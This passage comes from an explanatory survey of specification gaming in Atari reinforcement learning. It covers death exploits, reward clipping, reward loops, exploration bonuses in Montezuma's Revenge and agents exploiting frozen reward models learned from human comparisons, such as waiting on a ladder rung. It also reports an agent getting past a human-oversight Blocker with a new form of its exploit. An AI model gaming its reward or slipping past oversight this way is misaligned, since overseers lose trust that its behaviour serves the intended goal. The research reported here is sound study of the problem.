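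An early version of the Blocker worked well for 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found a new version of the exploit, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The researchers presume that the Blocker let these deaths through because its training data rarely showed the agent in this position. They compare the agent's trial and error to a search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a network to make a mistake.

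The researchers then went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the Blocker. Without oversight, the agent had died about once every 200 frames. It died on average once every 500 frames with the early Blocker and once every 10,000 with the retrained one, still short of the goal of zero deaths.

For comparison, the researchers trained an agent that was penalised for dying but could still carry out the fatal action, and this worked less well. They made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so the exploit could no longer increase its total reward. The agent still died occasionally. In Pong, where they ran the same comparison with a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, they traced the problem to forgetting. An agent that avoids a mistake for long enough stops encountering it, and further training can undo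 what it learned. They did not test for forgetting in Road Runner, but the Pong result shows that a better reward may fail to produce the behaviour it makes optimal.

Human oversight also takes a lot of time. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch an agent play 100 million frames of a harder game such as Montezuma's Revenge.

### Whether a lost life should end the episode

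Ending the training episode whenever the agent lost a life, as DQN's developers did, would probably have stopped the Road Runner exploit with less effort. The points from repeating Level 1 would then no longer add to the agent's estimate of the value of dying.

*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes this rule as essential to DQN's performance, and as reasonable because it is hard to imagine a situation where losing a life is the best thing to do. In Q*bert, though, an agent can gain enough by losing a life to make up for the loss. In Road Runner, losing a life is the best option for an agent that cannot yet play Level 2.

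*Observe and Look Further* (2018) points out that the rule makes agents averse to risk, since they can earn no further reward after an action that ends the episode. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for this kind of research, finds that the rule helps in some of the simpler games. But it also cites earlier work in which the rule hurt performance in other games, because the agent could not learn the true consequences of losing a life. In Road Runner, however, the true consequence is another turn on an easy level, so hiding it from the agent is desirable.

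Researchers can also mark a lost life as an ending in the training data while letting the game continue, so the agent still sees later parts of the game. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compared agents with and without this information on three games and concluded that their results are not comparable, which matters for ranking algorithms. Marking lost lives this way still seems a sensible use of knowledge about the game if the only goal is an agent that doesn't kill itself for points.

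Points awarded around a death can mislead an agent even when dying brings no real advantage. In Centipede, losing a life sets off a stream of small rewards. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests, without testing the idea, that its method may have done poorly there because it learned to associate small rewards with large ones and so predicted too high a return from dying.

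### River Raid: fuel that is worth more unshot

In River Raid the player flies a plane that uses up fuel. Shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while picking it up earns none but lets the plane fly longer. Toromanoff and colleagues found that general-purpose agents did not learn that the containers were useful to collect, and so died quickly. They attribute this to the agents' lack of basic human knowledge and expect the problem to persist even with smart exploration. They do not report how many containers the agents shot or picked up.

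Discounting could lead even an agent that understood fuel perfectly to shoot fuel containers instead of collecting them. Suppose the plane earns 1 point every ten steps and has enough fuel for 500 more steps. Shooting a container earns 1 point. Collecting it adds 200 steps of flight, and so 20 points, but these arrive only after the present fuel would have run out. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, those 20 points are worth about 0.06 points now, so the agent should shoot. With γ = 0.999, they are worth about 11 points, so it should collect the fuel.

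But that cannot be the whole explanation. If the plane has fuel for only 50 more steps, the extra flight is worth about 5.5 points even with γ = 0.99. An agent that had learned what fuel does would therefore shoot containers while its tank was full and refuel when it was nearly empty.

Similar evidence comes from Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine with limited oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained policies with an evolution strategy, and most of them dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and quickly died for lack of oxygen. The evolution strategy did not discount future rewards, so a short horizon did not cause this failure. The researchers think training got stuck on this simple policy because it scored so much better than random play.

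A small reward for refuelling would probably have helped in River Raid, because it would have given the agent a reason to touch the fuel containers. But the agent might then have circled between containers, as the CoastRunners boat did between targets. Basing the reward on a potential that rises with the fuel level would avoid this. Ending the episode at a lost life might also help a little, because the agent would lose more future reward when it ran out of fuel. Toromanoff and colleagues did not do so, because they wanted to test agents without knowledge of particular games.

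### Bowling and the effects of clipping

Agents have trouble learning the value of fuel because it raises the score only later. In Bowling, the score is informative, but clipping the reward removes that information, so the agent that Toromanoff and colleagues trained avoided strikes.

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when all rewards in a game are either zero or greater than one, clipping makes the agent maximise how often it scores instead of how much. The number of scoring events can be a good substitute for the total score where all points are worth about the same. In Bowling the two aims differ, because good play produces fewer and larger rewards.

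Clipping can also distort penalties. In Space Fortress, a game in which a ship has to destroy a fortress, the penalty is 100 points for losing the ship and 2 for firing a missile. Clipping reduced both penalties to 1, so the agent's reward no longer reflected that losing the ship was worse. *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (2018) reduced the missile penalty to 0.05 points, and the agent was then able to learn the game. This fix required someone to notice that clipping had made the two penalties equal.

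Unclipped rewards alone might not have been enough in Bowling. If a perfect game took 1,000 steps and earned its 300 points all at once at the end, they would be worth about 0.01 points at the start with γ = 0.99, and about 110 with γ = 0.999. The agent would need both the true reward and a longer horizon. *Observe and Look Further* uses the game's raw rewards and raises γ to 0.999, which extends the effective planning horizon from about 100 steps to 1,000. Learning had previously become unstable in some games at such a high γ, so the paper adds a term to the training objective.

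A longer horizon does not always improve learning. Hessel and colleagues tested a range of discount factors (γ) on a row of nine positions, where an agent earned most by walking to the right-hand end. It learned best with γ between 0.5 and 0.9. When the agent adjusted γ itself during training, it did about as well as with the best fixed value. Hessel and colleagues also report that on the Atari games, such adaptive methods, including Pop-Art, which adjusts to the size of rewards, could replace the usual hand-made settings and remain competitive overall.

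Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that policies trained on the true score, without reward clipping, also sometimes pursue high rewards at the expense of a game's main objective. Their best policy in Space Invaders hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared. In Alien, a policy picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then went to where new enemies appear to collect points for killing them, but it could not tell when the invincibility ended. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* also found that agents did worse at some games without clipping, because removing it changes the nature of the problem.

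### Agents stuck in small loops

In Bank Heist, the agent kept collecting the same reappearing bonus. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The agent quickly found a loop that gave a small but steady reward, and repeated it for the rest of training.

They suspect that clipping makes this worse in Kangaroo, where the agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. Reaching a new level may earn a large bonus, but clipping makes it worth no more than any other reward. Even with the full bonus, the agent would have to reach the next level at least once to learn about it. A better reward or a longer horizon would therefore have to be combined with more exploration.

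Researchers have disagreed about how long such an episode should run. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend no practical limit on playing time, and end an episode only after five minutes without any reward. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objects that in games like Kangaroo an agent may then loop forever, and proposes a limit of 30 minutes. The objection is sound, since an agent in a loop keeps earning rewards and never triggers the five-minute rule. But a 30-minute limit only stops the loop, and gives the agent no reason to leave it sooner unless the agent has already found something else in the game that earns more within the 30 minutes.

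## Montezuma's Revenge: rewards that lie behind many unrewarded steps

The agents in Kangaroo and Bank Heist got stuck because they found a small reward and kept collecting it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game in which an explorer searches a maze of underground rooms for treasure, early agents usually found no reward. The first level has 24 rooms with keys, locked doors, jewels and many ways to die. It became the best-known test of learning from rare rewards, and between 2016 and 2020 the best reported scores rose from a few thousand points to more than a million, although none of the methods behind this rise taught the agent what a key is for.

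### The first room

*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves that lead to the first reward. The explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump from there to a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump over a rolling skull, and climb a third ladder to the key, which earns points when taken. The explorer then has to carry the key back to a locked door, and opening the door earns more points. None of the other moves earns anything.

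An agent that presses buttons at random has to do all this by luck. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of five probabilities, one for each of the three ladders, one for the rope and one for the skull. To use invented numbers, suppose that random play gets past each obstacle one time in five and that a life lasts 150 steps. The agent then reaches the key in one life out of 5⁵, or 3,125, which is about once every 470,000 steps. These numbers are chosen to come close to the paper's estimate for the real game, about one reward every half a million steps. With ten such obstacles before the first reward instead of five, the agent would need about 1.5 billion steps.

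*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* reports that the 2015 version of DQN scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames. If each step lasts four frames, as is usual, that is 50 million steps. A purely random agent would have found the key about 100 times in that many steps, so bad luck doesn't fully explain the score. DQN probably found the key less often, because it acts at random only a small part of the time once training is under way. It also had to learn from a handful of rewards among millions of unrewarded steps.

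Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) also say, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, that early agents' trouble with the first room is "not necessarily a failure of exploration", since even a random agent gets out of it every few million steps. Later agents averaged about 2,500 points without a special exploration method. Discounting also matters, because the rewards are often hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away is worth 5 percent of its undiscounted value, and with γ = 0.999 it is worth 74 percent. Burda and colleagues found that raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for the game's own rewards greatly improved their agent's score.

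### What people know before they start

People don't need half a million steps to find the key, because they can see that it is a key. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much this kind of knowledge helps. They built a small platform game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. The player wins by taking the key and then reaching the door, and gets no reward before that.

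The researchers then changed how the game looked while keeping its layout and shortest solution the same. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and asked them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, without telling them the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
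| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

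In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. So people were using the pictures to work out what would earn a reward before they had received any.

In Dubey and colleagues' ranking, the most helpful prior knowledge is the general idea that things which stand out from the background are worth a visit. A person who has no idea what a block does will still walk over to it, and this alone makes the search much shorter. The expectation that things which look alike behave alike ranks second. Knowledge of what particular objects mean, such as what a key is for, and of which surfaces one can stand on or climb comes next, and knowledge of how to operate objects comes last.

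The ranking is less secure than it looks in the table. The decoys were added to the version with plain blocks, so its players had lost two kinds of knowledge. Going from the original to plain blocks added 2.5 minutes, and the decoys added another 3.4. Similarly, the textured background added 2.9 minutes, and making every platform look different added another 2.9. By these increments, the idea that objects are worth visiting still ranks first, but by a small margin, and similarity is no more important than knowing what one can stand on.

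The altered games might also have been harder to see. To check this, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a simpler game, since the full one was too large for it. The agent needed about as many steps as in the original in the versions without meaningful pictures, with decoys, or with a textured background. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attributed to the design of its neural network. They averaged only the training runs that succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agent failed more often in some versions.

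Even the 20 minutes people took on the version without visual cues would be very fast for an agent. People made roughly 3,000 actions a minute in the simpler game. At that rate, 20 minutes is about 60,000 actions, while the agent needed about 4 million to solve the simpler game. These players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves the figure left. They could also memorise the route, and many said this was the only way to finish.

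Knowledge of this kind can also mislead. In another small game, the researchers placed a princess in plain view and hid other rewards in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Paying the agent to see new things

The agent earns no points on the way to the key, so researchers added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A reward that the training system computes, instead of reading from the game's score, is called an intrinsic reward. In a game with few possible states, the system could count the visits to each one and give a smaller reward as the count rose. But Atari screens hardly ever repeat exactly, so almost every count would stay at zero.

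Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the counts with an estimate that they call a pseudo-count. A statistical model of the game's images gives each frame a probability ρ, learns from that frame, and then gives it a new probability ρ′. Seeing a familiar frame once more hardly changes its probability, while seeing a strange one raises it by a large factor. The pseudo-count is

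N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

and the bonus is 0.05 / √(N + 0.01). If the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.011, N is about 10 and the bonus about 0.016. For a completely new frame N is 0 and the bonus is 0.5.

With this bonus, a DQN-type agent learned within 50 million frames to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points after 100 million frames, though Burda and colleagues list an average of 3,700 as the best earlier result of this kind. A room behind a door was a new picture, which made it worth reaching even if the agent did not understand that the key opens doors.

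Burda and colleagues used prediction errors instead, in a method called random network distillation. Two neural networks receive each frame. One has random weights that never change, and it turns the frame into a list of arbitrary numbers. The other learns to produce the same numbers for the frames the agent has visited. Its error is larger on unfamiliar frames than on familiar ones, and the agent receives this error as a bonus reward.

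An agent trained on this bonus alone found more than half of the rooms, and in one run it found 21. With the score added, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus. The usual figure for an average human player is 4,753. In one longer run the agent visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level once, for 17,500 points. The researchers trained it with sticky actions, meaning that the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses.

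They also had to decide how a "game over" should affect each kind of reward. They let the value of future novelty carry over into the next game, because an agent that loses all of it by dying will avoid risky jumps. They did not carry over the value of future score, because an agent could then die on purpose to collect an early reward again, much as in Road Runner.

Random network distillation is still used, for example in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) combined a long-term novelty bonus of this type with one that resets every episode. A controller set how much weight the agent gave to novelty and how far ahead it planned. Agent57 was the first agent to score above the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge, and it too did so without prior knowledge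 of keys or skulls.

### Starting next to the key

Salimans and Chen avoided most of the search by recording a single human playthrough and starting training near its end. Once at least 20 percent of the agent's attempts matched or beat the human's score from that point on, they moved the starting point back a little. For the first key, the agent initially starts right in front of it and needs only to jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder, then before the skull, then on the rope, and finally where the game begins.

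They explain the gain with a simple cliff walk, where one of two actions at each position leads forward and the other leads over the edge. With 20 positions, an agent that starts at the beginning needs about 2²⁰, or roughly a million, random steps to reach the only reward. If the agent instead starts one position from the end and its starting point is gradually moved back, each task is easy, and the total effort grows with the square of the number of positions, which is 400 here.

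The human playthrough, by self-described novices who used a tool to rewind the game after mistakes, scored 71,500 points. The trained agent scored 74,500, partly by picking up more diamonds. With sticky actions its average fell to 10,000, so it had learned to play well mainly along one familiar route. The agent did not have to discover that the key was worth fetching, because a person had already fetched it. People can also help by judging an agent's play, although in this game an agent with a reward learned from such judgments got stuck on a ladder.

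*Go-Explore* (2019) removed the need for a human demonstration. Its method shrinks each frame to a very coarse picture and treats frames that shrink to the same picture as one place. It records every place it reaches, restores the emulator to one of them, and explores from there to find new ones. A second phase uses the best route as the demonstration for Salimans and Chen's method. Uber's announcement, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, emphasizes that no person had to solve the game first.

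The search phase averaged 57,439 points without any game-specific knowledge. It ran on a version of the game without randomness, where the same button presses always have the same effect. Irpan (2018) objected that the search depends on this, or on being able to restore any earlier state, and that the second phase also needs a resettable simulator. Toromanoff and colleagues insisted on the same randomness in training as in testing, because this is closer to realistic tasks, and in 2019 they still called the game unsolved by general algorithms. These objections are fair if the question is how an agent might learn in a world where it cannot return to earlier states at will. But restoring states was very informative about what made the game hard, because it left the scoring unchanged and removed only the need to travel back to places the agent had already reached.

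A later paper from the same project, *First return, then explore* (2020), reports scores well above the human record of 1.2 million. To reach those scores, the researchers had to patch the same score rollover that occurs in Asterix.

### Skulls, room boundaries and flowers

A novelty bonus is itself a proxy reward. Researchers want the agent to explore because exploring leads to keys and doors, but the agent can collect the bonus without getting any closer to them.

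Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often stayed near dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in and out between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They suggested, but did not test, that such moments might keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. The agent lost no points that it could reliably have earned, but it was no longer exploring usefully.

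A more persistent failure occurred in an agent whose bonus came from errors in predicting the next screen. It kept crossing the boundary between two rooms and averaged 400 points. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step would carry the explorer across, so the agent's predictions never improved and the bonus never ran out. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which such an agent would watch static forever. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its second network only has to predict a fixed, deterministic function of the current screen.

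An agent in the role-playing game Pokémon Red ran into a related problem. Dharna and colleagues quote its developer, Peter Whidden, who wanted it to explore the map. His program stored shrunken images of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all the stored ones. This got the agent out of its starting room, but it then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about.

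If ten small animations switched independently between two images, one spot on the map would have 1,024 different appearances, even with no one walking past. Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map.

The fix works because walking to a new place changes most of the screen, while a flower changes very little of it. It would probably work less well in Montezuma's Revenge, where taking a key also changes very little of the screen. Dharna and colleagues consider giving the agent descriptions such as "flowers" instead of pixels, but they warn that it might then find some other useless kind of novelty. They expect that agents will need some form of curiosity to solve hard problems, and that it will become harder to tell what attracts their curiosity.

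Go-Explore ran into bugs in the game. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the best route used a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse", and the researchers removed these routes so that they would not inflate the scores. In the 2020 work, a version that returned to earlier places by playing, instead of restoring the emulator, learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards. It then often reached the treasure room on its last life, where another bug blocks the way to the next level. For this version, the researchers ended the episode at the first death, as DQN's developers had done.

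### The key that came back

Salimans and Chen's agent took a key that had reappeared during its 12 minutes of play, which let it continue by a different route from the human's. The notes published with the code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, say that the agent exploited "a flaw in the emulator". The paper instead describes the reappearing key as a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen had not known about, and that appears after enough time has passed.

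The paper's account is very likely right. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which also uses Montezuma's Revenge to test exploration, likewise treats the key's return after a delay as normal. If so, the agent played fairly. It had learned, as an expert player might, a rule of the game that the human demonstrators had missed.

The 2026 paper reports a bug that lets the agent use this otherwise harmless rule to score unlimited points. In the middle room of each level, the explorer can jump left from a rope and approach the platform where a skull rolls. If it touches the platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives a reward, although no door has opened. The agent can then go back to the first room, wait for the key to return and repeat the process. This kept the agent on one level and stopped it from exploring further.

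### Whether the score is to blame

Many researchers treat Montezuma's Revenge as an exploration problem and see nothing wrong with its reward. To score points, a player has to take keys, open doors and stay alive, which is also what the game is about. Salimans and Chen's demonstration experiment supports this view. They kept the score as the reward and changed only where each episode began, and an ordinary learning algorithm then got much further than before. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) concludes that finding the rewards is harder in such games than learning from them. It also reports that the method failed in Gravitar and Pitfall, and in some runs of Montezuma's Revenge, so learning from the rewards was still hard.

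The score was also arguably designed for players who already know what keys are for. The experiment by Dubey and colleagues supports this: when the key was drawn as a plain block, most players no longer went to it first. But those players still finished in 4.3 minutes, so what an agent lacks is mostly the habit of treating the few distinct things on the screen as places to go, rather than knowledge about keys.

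These views are compatible, at least for the first room, where a reward can reflect the outcome correctly and still be useless to a beginner. They conflict over how players should use their keys. According to Burda and colleagues, the first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door and is then used up, and the last room lies behind two doors. The player therefore has to save keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Their agent rarely did so. In another game, where keys were useful only for opening chests, agents made the opposite mistake and valued keys too highly.

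As with the fuel in River Raid, taking the immediate points could be the correct choice if the agent has a short horizon. If an easy door gave 1 point now and saving the key led to 10 points a thousand steps later, the agent should open the easy door with γ = 0.99 and wait with γ = 0.999. Burda and colleagues used 0.999 for the score in their main comparisons, so discounting alone probably does not explain the failure. They say that the novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the points lost early on, and that the agent only rarely discovered the strategy by chance. A person who sees two locked doors and holds two keys could work out the strategy from what is on the screen.

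The bug reported in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the claim that the reward was right. If the explorer can trade the same key for points indefinitely, an agent maximizing undiscounted score with no time limit does best by never leaving the level. That makes the game much more like CoastRunners than it is usually thought to be. Early agents could not exploit this loop because they could not reliably reach the key. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* detects the loop with a check written specifically for this game, which compares a 20-by-20-pixel patch with stored images of the middle room.

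## Reward functions learned from human judgement: the ladder and the score display

The rewards in the games so far came from rules written in advance, usually the game's own scoring. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), published six months after the company's post on CoastRunners, describes a way to do without such rules. A person watches short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better ones, and a neural network learns from these choices what to reward. Dario Amodei, who worked on both posts, had already suggested human feedback as a way to correct the boat's behaviour.

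The method relies on people's ability to recognise good behaviour, which they often have even when they can neither define nor demonstrate that behaviour. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand for a simulated robot's backflip. A person then spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, which produced a more elegant backflip. DeepMind (2017), which worked with OpenAI on the method, stressed that it lets people without technical experience teach an agent a complex goal.

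### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained the policy alongside a second network, the reward model, which takes the last four screen images and outputs a reward. From time to time a person sees two clips of the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the one they prefer, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than numerical scores.

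The reward model is fitted so that it predicts the person's choices. If R(A) is the sum of its rewards over clip A, and R(B) the sum over clip B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 0.5 if the sums are equal, about 0.73 if A's sum is higher by 1, and about 0.95 if A's sum is higher by 3. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

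Training then adjusts the network to reduce its prediction error, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the error is about 0.31 when the person chose A and about 1.31 when the person chose B, so the network changes more in the second case. If the person called a tie, training moves the two sums closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so that a single mistake would not distort the model too much.

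The agent trains on the model's rewards while people keep comparing new clips. With about 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents learned substantially in most of the seven Atari games, although they often did worse than agents trained on the score. In the racing game Enduro, they did better than the same algorithm trained on the score. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. With about 1,300 comparisons, the researchers also taught an agent to drive level with the other cars, which the score does not reward.

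The method had weaknesses from the start. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object came from the same project, and OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so people could judge depth. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the same volley going endlessly.

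### Nine games with an expert's help

In games like Montezuma's Revenge, human comparisons alone achieve little, because an untrained agent rarely does anything worth preferring. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) therefore added recordings of an expert game tester. The policy first learned to imitate the expert. Then it trained for 50 million steps on the output of a reward model, which learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips.

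In most of the experiments a program made the comparisons, always preferring the clip that earned more points in the game. This let the researchers run many experiments and check the learned reward against the real one. In others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning did the comparing. Some runs also included automatic comparisons in which a clip of the expert always beat a clip of the agent. (Later researchers have taken comparisons from language models, including for NetHack.)

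The agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games with only about 1,000 comparisons. Without the recordings, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, a detective game. The following scores for six of the games come from runs that used both the program's comparisons and the automatic ones.

| Game | Expert's average | Agent with learned reward | Agent with the game's reward |
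|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents with a learned reward received much less feedback, since the comparisons covered less than 1 percent of their experience. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface for air, partly because the penalty at the end of a game was small and staying under water gave it more time to shoot. Bringing divers to the surface earns far more than shooting, but a comparison records only which clip was better, not by how much. A clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 or 100, and the recorded result is the same, so some of the information that reward clipping destroys is also hard to recover from comparisons.

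### Agents trained on a fixed reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though having a well-trained reward model from the beginning should have made training easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The model's predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

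*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes what two of these agents did. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed the ladder on the way to the key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed.

Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, quotes explanations that accompany the researchers' videos. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model gives its reward too early, for an action that seems to lead to grabbing the key but doesn't. In Private Eye, it rewards actions that seem to lead to a suspect's capture, and in Hero, it rewards shots that barely miss a spider.

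Ibarz and colleagues attribute such loopholes to imprecise timing. Their reward models matched the true reward fairly well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, probably because people compare whole clips and don't mark which frame made one better. Suppose a successful agent always takes the key within ten steps of reaching the top rung. Most clips showing the top rung then also show the agent taking the key, so the model can predict the comparisons almost as well by rewarding the rung as by rewarding the key. This does no harm as long as the agent goes on to the key, but a new agent can stop on the rung and collect the misplaced reward at every step.

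Even a small error in the reward model can make staying on the rung worth more than taking the key. These agents had a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a reward of p at every step forever is worth 100p. If the model gives a reward of 1 for taking the key and nothing afterwards, staying on the rung is worth more whenever each step there earns over 0.01.

### What continued feedback changed

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When the comparisons continued during training, the agent's score dropped only temporarily while its predicted reward rose. If an agent starts to wait on the ladder, new clips will show it waiting. The agent scores no points in these clips or in clips where it stands elsewhere, so the program that compares them records a tie. Enough ties lower the predicted reward for the rung to that of any other place where nothing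 happens.

This is good evidence that feedback has to keep up with the agent, but the program, unlike people, could read the true score, so it never misjudged a clip. Human feedback worked about as well as the program's in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, even though people also kept comparing clips throughout training.

Some of this came from mistakes in the human labels. Between 5 and 10 percent were wrong, which mattered little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. The labellers' preferences also differed from the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

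People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, perhaps to encourage it. Ibarz and colleagues found that these choices created "reward pits", where the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour. More comparisons of the same kind would presumably not have helped, since the reward model was reproducing the preferences people had expressed.

### A reward model that depended on the score digits

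Both teams covered the score display with a black rectangle in all of these Atari experiments, because a reward model could otherwise infer the reward from the digits. Michaud, Gleave and Russell left the display visible in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) and examined what the reward models had learned.

The researchers fitted their reward models directly to the game's own reward, 1 when a point was scored and 0 otherwise, on recordings of a skilled agent's play, instead of training them on comparisons. This is an easier task than learning from people's choices, so it should give more accurate models.

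The researchers made occlusion maps to see which parts of the screen a model used. They blurred one small region of the image, recorded how much the predicted reward changed, and repeated this across the screen. Regions where blurring changed the prediction a lot appear bright on the map. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the brightest region was usually around the ball, while in Seaquest it was the score display.

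In Seaquest, the score digits change in the same step as the reward, so the model could predict the reward by detecting any change in those pixels, even if it couldn't read the digits. Breakout also displays a score, but its digits change one step after the reward arrives, too late to help predict it. A person playing Seaquest would also look at the score to see whether a shot had counted, but would know that the shot earned the points.

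When the researchers removed the display and ran the same models, the Breakout model's output stayed the same, but the Seaquest model's became very noisy. They also trained new agents for 10 million steps in each version of the game.

| Game | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
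| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

The Seaquest agent with the learned reward lost about a quarter of its return when the display disappeared. The Breakout agent lost more than a third, although its reward model was unaffected. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so something other than the reward model was involved. It may have been chance, since the table has only one figure for each condition. The Seaquest result therefore doesn't show that a reward model's dependence on the digits makes an agent fail when they are removed.

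A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests why a wrong reward model can still produce good play. An agent had to reach a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners of a small grid. The reward model received pictures of the grid before and after each step. The true reward is 1 if the agent has just covered a goal block. The model seemed to have learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal block is visible after the step and 1 otherwise. The two rules always agree in training, because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

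Michaud and colleagues tested this with images they altered by hand. When they deleted the block, the model's output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a block. When they put a block in each corner and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0. They then used this model to train an agent in a grid that always had two blocks, and the agent did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The model's output was about 0 when the agent was on a block and slightly below 0 everywhere else, so reaching a block was still the best option. But if the grid had also contained an object that deleted the goal blocks, the agent would have had an incentive to go to that object instead.

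Occlusion maps can show that a model uses the wrong cue, but not whether an agent trained on it will misbehave. Covering the score display is a sensible precaution, but it has to be done consistently. Ibarz and colleagues found by accident that covering it slightly differently in the expert's recordings than in the agent's own play reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on the recordings.

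### When people choose the means

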